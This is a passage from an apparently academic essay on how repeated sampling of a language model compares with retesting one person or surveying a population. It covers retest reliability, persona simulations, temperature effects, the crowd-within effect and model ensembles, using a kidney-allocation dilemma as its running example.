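The three accounts also differ on what the ethicist should do with her ten answers. If Achen's account applies, the majority verdict is the best estimate of what the respondent thinks, because the errors tend to cancel out. If Converse's account applies, the respondent has no opinion to estimate. If the respondent samples considerations, "70 per cent for A" describes its view better than "A" does. Someone who wants a single verdict may still prefer the majority, but she should not call it the respondent's real opinion.

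The ethicist can test Converse's account on a model far more easily than Converse could test it on people, because she can ask as often as she likes. A respondent with no attitude should choose each patient about equally often, or follow something irrelevant, such as which patient the prompt lists first. If the model usually chooses one patient, but usually chooses the other when she swaps their circumstances, Converse's account does not fit the answers, although each answer could still come from one consideration drawn at random.

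### How consistent models are when asked again

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) reports the broadest retest of recent models. In it, 31 language models answered workplace questionnaires in the role of real Lithuanian employees, using profiles with details such as age, job and education. Each model answered 20 times for each of 30 profiles. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a median of 0.87. Twenty-three of the 31 models matched or exceeded a published human value of 0.78.

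On this evidence, most models are at least as repeatable as people when they answer questionnaires in an assigned role. But these figures are for scores on whole scales, and adding up many answers averages out much of the random variation in each. If single answers had an intraclass correlation of 0.3 and their random variation were independent, the total of 15 answers would have an intraclass correlation of about 0.87 (15 × 0.3 / (1 + 14 × 0.3)). So the median of 0.87 does not show that models are steadier than the people in the kidney study, where the value of about 0.6 was for a single choice.

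Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, took their human standard from a Rasch model instead of a retest. They fitted the model to answers from 6,245 South Korean adults about their skills with computers and mobile devices. A Rasch model gives the probability of each answer from the difference between a person's skill and the difficulty of the item, so it implies how much answers should vary for someone of a given skill. They then asked the open-weight language model gpt-oss-120b to answer as 200 personas on three occasions, at a temperature of 1. The variance within a persona was 38% of the variance the Rasch model implied for the computer questions and 34% for the mobile questions.

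The language model was therefore much more predictable than the Rasch model implies for people. This does not show that it was more consistent than the same people would have been if asked again. Two people with equal skill may give different answers because one has installed a printer and the other has not, and each might repeat her own answer every time. A Rasch model fitted to a single round of answers cannot distinguish such differences between people from one person changing her answer. Song and Hong note that they had no human retest data and that asking the language model repeatedly is not a substitute for it.

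Both studies also found that a model's answers can be repeatable and still imitate people's answers poorly. In Song and Hong's data, people chose the lowest category ("not at all") for 21.5 per cent of the computer questions, but the personas chose it for only 0.2 per cent. The model mostly chose the second-lowest category even when the researchers told it that a persona had not used the internet in the past month. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's data, a simple classifier could tell every model's answers from the employees', usually almost perfectly.

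It is also unclear what stays the same between a model's answers to questionnaires about its own character. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models at a temperature of 1, with one question per request. One dimension accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance in the models' questionnaire scores. It seems to reflect partly how readily a model attributes experiences to itself and partly how much it gives socially desirable answers. A model that always denies feeling anxious may therefore be repeating a trained way of talking about itself, and a high retest score would not show that it has a calm temperament.

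### Why the comparison is unequal

Memory makes people's answers more consistent, an effect absent from a model's resamples. Researchers can weaken this effect but not remove it. Between the first two rounds of the sacrificial dilemmas, researchers changed the characters' names. Boerstler and colleagues hid the repeated pairs among dozens of others and shuffled the order of the patients and their features. Even so, a participant who attended every session of the larger study saw each repeated pair 20 times, and some people probably recognised it.

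Because the kidney studies shuffled the patients and their features, the human figures include any change that the new order caused. A retest that sends a model an identical prompt leaves out this source of variation, which can be large. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that two runs of the same questionnaire differed by 0.05 points per item on average, while switching from Lithuanian to English moved the averages by 0.26 points. To match the kidney studies, the ethicist would have to shuffle the order for the model too.

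Elapsed time has the opposite effect, because people's views and moods can change between sessions. If the ethicist waits several months before resampling the model, to make the comparison fairer, the provider may have changed or withdrawn it by then. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė could not finish one of their tests on four models because the services that hosted them had retired them or kept limiting access. A model with a similar name is not a reliable substitute. On the dimension that Plisiecki and colleagues found, the 50 models' scores ranged from −10.34 to 8.05. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, while GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score, −10.34.

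Assigned personas may inflate a model's reliability because the researcher decides how much the personas differ, as in the study of personas with ADHD symptoms. If the average scores of Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's 30 profiles were a third as far apart, with the same variation between repeats, an intraclass correlation of 0.87 would fall to about 0.43. A detailed profile can also narrow the range of plausible answers, and the ethicist's prompt contains no profile.

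She could avoid most of these difficulties by giving the model each of Boerstler and colleagues' hard pairs in 20 new conversations, shuffled in the same way, and comparing its minority share with those of the 52 participants. But the result would still depend on the temperature, which has no human counterpart and which many providers no longer let her set. In the bare-letter version of her own question, the model chooses A 70 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 84 per cent at 0.5. The participants' average stability on the hard pairs was close to 84 per cent, so the same model could look like a typical participant at 0.5 and an unusually indecisive one at 1.

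## The comparison with many people asked once

If resampling is like polling many people, each new conversation can bring up a different character, so the model's answers should vary as different people's answers do. If half of all doctors would give the kidney to patient A, about half of the resampled answers should favor patient A too. Each character's views should also be related to each other as a person's are. A doctor's view on how much age should matter in allocating kidneys probably predicts her view on age and vaccines fairly well, but her views on immigration only weakly.

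If a question has only two options, a researcher can test only whether the model's samples and the people choose option A equally often, because that share also determines the variance of the answers. To compare the spread separately from the average, the researcher needs answers on a scale or to several questions.

### Simulated participants

The idea of polling a model comes from research that used models in place of human participants. Argyle and colleagues' *Out of One, Many* (2023) suggested that a model can represent different parts of a population if the prompt describes the respondent's demographic group. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai's *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2023) repeated classic experiments with simulated participants who differed in title and surname. In one experiment, the ultimatum game, a player proposes how to split $10 and the other player accepts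 the split or leaves both with nothing. The researchers used 10,000 pairs of names, such as Mr. Wagner and Ms. Huang. In the largest model they tried in this game, pairs that were more likely than usual to accept $1 were usually also more likely to accept $4, with a correlation above 0.9. A pair of names therefore behaved somewhat like a pair of stable participants.

Both groups wrote the differences between respondents into the prompt instead of relying on resampling alone to produce them. The ethicist's prompt describes two patients but no respondent, so these results do not show that her ten conversations reached ten different characters.

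Changing the names did not always produce variation either. Aher and colleagues also asked for estimates of obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium. People's estimates vary widely, but in several models, including GPT-4, most simulated participants gave exactly the right number. The researchers suspect that training models to be truthful caused this, because it did not happen in the older models they tested.

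### People who fit the same description

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, tested more directly whether repeated answers vary as people do. They took 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and described each one with 31 recorded facts. These were the person's country, nine facts about their life, such as age, education and health, and the importance they gave to 21 values, such as following rules or caring for nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 of the survey's questions in the role of each person, with a separate request for every question. Suchecki and Florès compared the models' answers with those of the real people.

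Many people could fit the same description. If the model in effect picks one of them each time, its repeated answers should differ as much as those people do. To estimate this variation, the researchers predicted people's answers from the 31 facts. They set the variance of people's answers to each question to 1, and the facts accounted for 0.192 of it on average. The remaining 0.808, the residual, is the variation among people that the description does not explain.

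They then gave GPT-5-mini 1,000 of the descriptions three times each, at its fixed temperature of 1. On the same scale, its answers to an identical prompt had an average variance of 0.098, about 12 per cent of the human residual. That share ranged from 4.5 per cent for life satisfaction to 31.5 per cent for whether the country needs loyalty towards its leaders. They did not retest Gemini because they had run it at temperature 0.

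The residual includes all the variation that the 31 facts don't explain. Suchecki and Florès mention personal history, momentary context and measurement error. Personal history creates lasting differences between people, but the other two can also make one person answer differently on another day. The 12 per cent figure is therefore a comparison of the model with a mix of variation between people and variation within one person.

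The survey data contain only one answer per person to each question, so they cannot separate the two. In a related calculation, the researchers tried several assumed values for the reliability of people's answers, meaning the share of the variance that would persist if the survey asked again. Three of those values give a rough split of the residual:

| Assumed reliability | Variance within one person | Lasting variance between people with the same description | GPT-5-mini's 0.098 as a share of the variance within one person | GPT-5-mini's 0.098 as a share of the lasting variance |
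|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 98% | 14% |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 33% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 20% | 32% |

If people's answers have a reliability of 0.9, GPT-5-mini's answers vary about as much as one person's would when asked again. If the reliability is 0.7, which is close to the retest correlation for the sacrificial dilemmas, they vary only a third as much. In every row, they vary far less than the answers of different people with the same description would, so the case against comparing resampling to polling many people does not depend on the assumed reliability.

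Changing the description had a much larger effect than resampling. Across all 14,000 descriptions, Gemini's answers had 87 per cent of the variance of people's answers and GPT-5-mini's had 62 per cent. Both models varied more than people did on whether children should learn obedience, but they hardly varied on interest in politics. GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for 89 per cent of the descriptions, while only 33 per cent of the real people had given that answer. A researcher can therefore get varied answers from a model by varying the prompt, but they may vary more or less than people's answers do.

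### Leaving facts out of the description

Someone who thinks resampling is like polling could object that a description with 31 facts leaves few possible personas. The ethicist's prompt leaves many more. Suchecki and Florès did not test a prompt without a description, but they did test shorter descriptions. For each question, they removed the three facts that best predicted GPT-5-mini's answers, then asked the model the question again for 1,000 people. For life satisfaction, the three facts were the person's feelings about their income, their health and their main activity.

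They wanted to know which other facts the model would use instead, but the result is also a good test of whether it samples from a population. Suppose the model picks at random from the people who fit a description. Without the fact about health, it would sometimes pick a healthy person and sometimes a sick one. Its answers would match the descriptions less closely, but over all 1,000 descriptions it would pick healthy and sick people about as often as before. The total variance should therefore stay the same, but the description should explain less of it.

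Instead, the total fell from 0.613 to 0.428, while the part that the description did not explain hardly changed, rising from 0.186 to 0.198. The total also fell, to 0.420, when the researchers kept the three rows in the prompt but marked the values as "not recorded". Without the health information, GPT-5-mini apparently answered more as if each person's health were typical than as if it had been chosen at random.

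This makes it less likely that a prompt with no description would produce a varied population. But the test removed only three of the 31 facts and covered only one model. The instructions may also have encouraged typical answers by telling the model to answer from the perspective of a "consumer profile" instead of as one particular person.

Suchecki and Florès also estimated the average answer of people with each description. GPT-5-mini's answers had a correlation of 0.55 with that average, higher than the 0.44 for the real people's own answers. But GPT-5-mini's answers had a correlation of only 0.26 with those of the individuals described, whereas predictions from a statistical model fitted to people's answers reached 0.44. Suchecki and Florès therefore compare GPT-5-mini to a judge who works out from a few clues what such a person would think.

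If they are right, resampling a model that plays an assigned persona is like asking one judge to predict again how someone else would answer. A judge who expects religious farmers to favour obedience has no reason to predict something else the next day, even though she knows that they disagree with each other. This comparison fits the ethicist's question less well, because she asked the model to choose a patient, not to predict anyone's choice.

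### Correlations between questions

Suchecki and Florès also measured how strongly the answers to different questions were correlated. They used the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent dimensions complete sets of answers vary along. With 15 questions, the ratio is 15 if the answers to different questions are unrelated, and 1 if the answer to any one question determines all the others. The ratio was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini.

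The formula is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between the questions, meaning the variances along its principal components. For 15 questions, the eigenvalues add up to 15 and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared correlations in the table. The formula therefore simplifies to

participation ratio = 225 / (15 + 210 × r²)

where r² is the average squared correlation between two different questions. Working backwards, the typical correlation is about 0.20 for people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. A simulated respondent's answer to one question therefore gives away more about its other answers than a real person's would. The researchers suggest that the models rely on the same few values for many different questions.

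Random errors in people's answers probably explain part of the gap, because they weaken the correlations between questions. Correcting both sets of answers for error gives about seven dimensions for people and four for GPT-5-mini, if people's answers have a reliability of 0.7 on every question and GPT-5-mini's have 0.825, the average the researchers measured. The gap is then smaller in absolute terms but about as large in proportion.

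The model answered each question in a separate conversation, so these correlations come from differences between descriptions. They do not show how its answers to several questions would correlate if it chose its own persona. The ethicist would have to test that by branching conversations after a shared opening, as described earlier.

### Raising the temperature

If resamples vary too little, a researcher might try a higher temperature. Brousse and Radpour (2026) tried this in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, using sentences with "even" or "only". "Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike is not very capable, while "Only Mike can bake a cake" suggests that he is unusually capable. In the study, 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B rated the ability of the person in each sentence from 1 to 5. The model answered each prompt 20 times at a temperature of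 1.

People's ratings averaged 2.07 for the "even" sentences and 4.31 for the "only" sentences. The model's ratings averaged 1.41 and 5.00, with the top rating in all 2,400 of its answers for the "only" sentences. Its answers remained highly stable when the researchers varied the temperature from 0 to 2 on some of the sentences.

This can happen because raising the temperature from 1 to 2 takes the square root of the odds between two answers. If the odds of a 5 against a 4 are 10,000 to 1 at a temperature of 1, they are still 100 to 1 at a temperature of 2, and 20 answers will probably all be 5s.

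Brousse and Radpour conclude that sampling a model many times differs from sampling many people, because the model's answers vary around one fixed judgement, while people really interpret the sentences differently. Their data support the claim about the model better than the claim about people. The people were not retested, so some of the variation between them could come from individuals who would answer differently if asked again. The sentences also had fairly clear implications, and the one model tested may not be typical.

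The kidney question is less one-sided, so temperature would have a larger effect on it. In the bare-letter version, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the share of A from 70 to 60 per cent. If 60 per cent of doctors choose A, the model's answers would match theirs exactly. But the match would come from making the odds of the two letters more even, so it would not be evidence that the model can simulate doctors with different values.

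### The worth of a second guess

Questions with a correct numerical answer allow a different test. If several people guess what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, some will guess too high and others too low, and averaging cancels part of the error. One person's repeated guesses also cancel to some extent. In 2008, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions of this kind and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either at once or three weeks later. They described the error that remains after averaging N guesses, as a fraction of the error of one guess, with the formula

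1 / [1 + k(N − 1)]

where k is the worth of another guess by the same person relative to a guess by someone else. They put k at about a tenth for an immediate second guess and about a third after three weeks. For two guesses the formula gives:

| Source of the second guess | k | Error after averaging (one guess = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, at once | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Same person, three weeks later | 1/3 | 0.75 |
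| Another person | 1 | 0.50 |

The measured improvements were smaller than the formula predicts, and the gap was wider after the delay. The mean squared error fell from 555 to 508 (8 per cent) in the immediate group and from 542 to 447 (18 per cent) in the delayed group. The improvements probably fell short because the formula leaves out mistakes that most people share. Averaging doesn't cancel these mistakes even when the second guess comes from someone else, so another person's guess would not halve the error either.

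The basic effect seems solid. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in a preregistered study, *Measuring the crowd within again*. They again found that the average of two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, whether people made the second guess immediately or three weeks later. They ran the study because earlier attempts to replicate the immediate effect had produced mixed results, and they knew of no attempt to replicate the delayed one.

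In principle, the ethicist could measure k for a model. Let b be the difference between the model's average guess and the truth, and σ² the variance of its guesses around that average. The expected squared error of one guess is b² + σ², and averaging N resamples lowers it to b² + σ²/N. Setting the improvement for two guesses equal to Vul and Pashler's formula gives

k = σ² / (σ² + 2b²)

If b² and σ² are equal, k is one third, and a second resample is worth about as much as a second guess from the same person three weeks later. But with ten resamples the error would fall to 0.55 of its original size, whereas Vul and Pashler's formula with k at one third gives 0.25. Resampling can remove the random part of the error but never b, so k is meaningful only for a stated number of guesses.

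A high k means only that random variation makes up most of the error. It would not prove that the model contains many respondents, because one careless respondent who is right on average would also have a k close to 1. A low k is more informative, because it means that the resamples mostly repeat the same mistake, as one person's guesses do. But people who share a misconception would also repeat the same mistake, so the ethicist would need to compare the resamples with people's answers to the same questions.

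Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, come fairly close to such a measurement. They asked ten models questions such as how many marbles fill a measuring cup, and took 30 answers to each question from each model. The median was consistently at least as accurate as the mean, the most common answer and the model's answer at temperature 0. They compare this to the "crowd within" one person.

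The size of the benefit varied greatly. On the questions about filling containers, GPT-4's median was off by an average of 100 per cent of the true value, and its temperature-0 answer by 104 per cent. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 49 and 655 per cent. Its median was slightly more accurate than that of a group of people, which was off by 57 per cent. The mean of the 30 answers was often much less accurate than the median, probably because a few answers were absurdly large. Some of the median's advantage may therefore come from limiting the effect of absurd answers rather than from combining different points of view.

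Chuang and colleagues do not report k, and we cannot calculate it from their comparisons. The formula requires the error of a typical single resample, but they used the answer at temperature 0, whose error can be higher or lower.

### Crowds made from one model

People can also improve their estimates by discussing them. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) tested whether models can do the same, using the small models Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In one study, three participants each estimated how many plastic disks were in a photographed jar, then exchanged short messages until they agreed on a number.

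When each group contained one of each model, the number they agreed on was more accurate than the average of their three original estimates. The mean squared error of the logarithms fell from 0.195 to 0.164. When a group consisted of three copies of one model, discussion produced no detectable improvement over averaging that model's own estimates, whichever of the three models was used. A statistical test gave moderate evidence that there was no benefit. Copies also gained nothing detectable from discussion in a second study, where they judged papers submitted to a machine-learning conference.

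This is some evidence against the polling reading. If three copies adopted different personas with different ways of estimating, they should have been able to learn from each other. But the experiment compares discussion with averaging, so it does not show that a second or third resample is useless. Mixed groups were also not always better. Three copies of Gemini estimated the disks more accurately than the mixed groups did, because Gemini was much better at this task than the other two models.

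Even different models share most of their errors. In the disk study, averaging the estimates of three different models lowered the mean squared error of a single estimate by only 15 per cent, from 0.230 to 0.195. Averaging three independent estimates with no shared bias would have lowered it by two thirds. Entering the 15 per cent in Vul and Pashler's formula with N = 3 gives a k of about 0.09. The measured 8 per cent for a person who guesses again at once implies the same k. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but adding another model's estimate clearly helped much less here than adding an independent one would have.

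Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, argues that the benefit of combining answers depends on how weakly their errors are correlated, not just on how widely the answers are spread. He collected forecasts from 15 different models on 254 questions from a prediction market. A method that learned to weight their forecasts was more accurate than any single model. Fifteen models with different training are a more plausible crowd than fifteen resamples of one model, but a researcher still has to check whether the models make different mistakes.

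### One result and two verdicts

Suppose the ethicist finds a pair of patients on which people split evenly. She asks a model about this pair in many new conversations, and it gives its less common answer 15 per cent of the time.

She first compares the model with individual people. On the hard kidney pairs that Boerstler and colleagues repeated, people gave their less common answer 12 to 14 per cent of the time, so the model's answers vary about as much as a typical person's. She then compares the model with the population. The variance of the model's answers is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, and the population's is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so by this comparison the model's answers vary only about half as much as they should.

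Both verdicts are correct, because 15 per cent is normal for one person but much too low for a population. If she chose the comparison after seeing the result, she could report either that the model is as consistent as a person or that it fails to reflect human disagreement.

Resampling alone cannot make the model match both the population's variance and one person's consistency on this question. To match the population's variance, the model would have to choose each patient half the time, so two of its answers would disagree 50 per cent of the time. Two answers from the same person disagreed only 17 to 20 per cent of the time on the hard kidney pairs. A group can be divided even when its members answer consistently, because each person keeps their own leaning from one occasion to the next. A model could do something similar only if part of the conversation fixed its leaning, which the ethicist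 could test by branching conversations from many different openings.

### Matching the comparison to the claim

The right comparison depends on what the researcher wants to claim about the model:

| Claim | What to measure in the model | What to measure in people |
|---|---|---|
| The model is as steady as one person | How often two resamples disagree | How often the same person's answers disagree |
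| The model's answers vary like a population's | The spread of its answers on a scale and the correlations between its answers to several questions | The same figures for many people, each asked once |
| The model's average answer matches people's | The average over many resamples and several fair wordings | The average over many people |

A hospital that wants a model to advise on individual cases should care about steadiness, because a patient's chances should not depend on which conversation the doctor opens. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that the model fails to represent the range of medical opinion. But if the hospital wants to use a model instead of surveying its doctors, it needs to learn how much they disagree and about what, which it couldn't learn from a perfectly steady model.

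A claim about averages doesn't require a model's answers to vary the way one person's or many people's do. Variation only affects how many answers the researcher needs for a precise estimate. Aher and colleagues, for example, simulated Stanley Milgram's experiment on obedience, in which an experimenter orders participants to give another person electric shocks. Of 100 simulated participants, 75 continued to the end, compared with 26 of 40 people, or 65 per cent, in the original. The standard errors are about 4 and 8 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Descriptions of Milgram's results were probably in the model's training data, which makes the similarity weaker evidence, so the researchers also tested a new scenario.

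In Suchecki and Florès's data, the differences between GPT-5-mini's average answers and people's are too large to be due to chance, so further resampling would not correct them. On a typical question, its average differed from people's by half a standard deviation. It almost exactly matched people's average on life satisfaction but was more than a standard deviation too positive about whether people try to be fair.

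A close match between averages would not settle the other two claims either, because a divided group and a single undecided respondent can have the same average.
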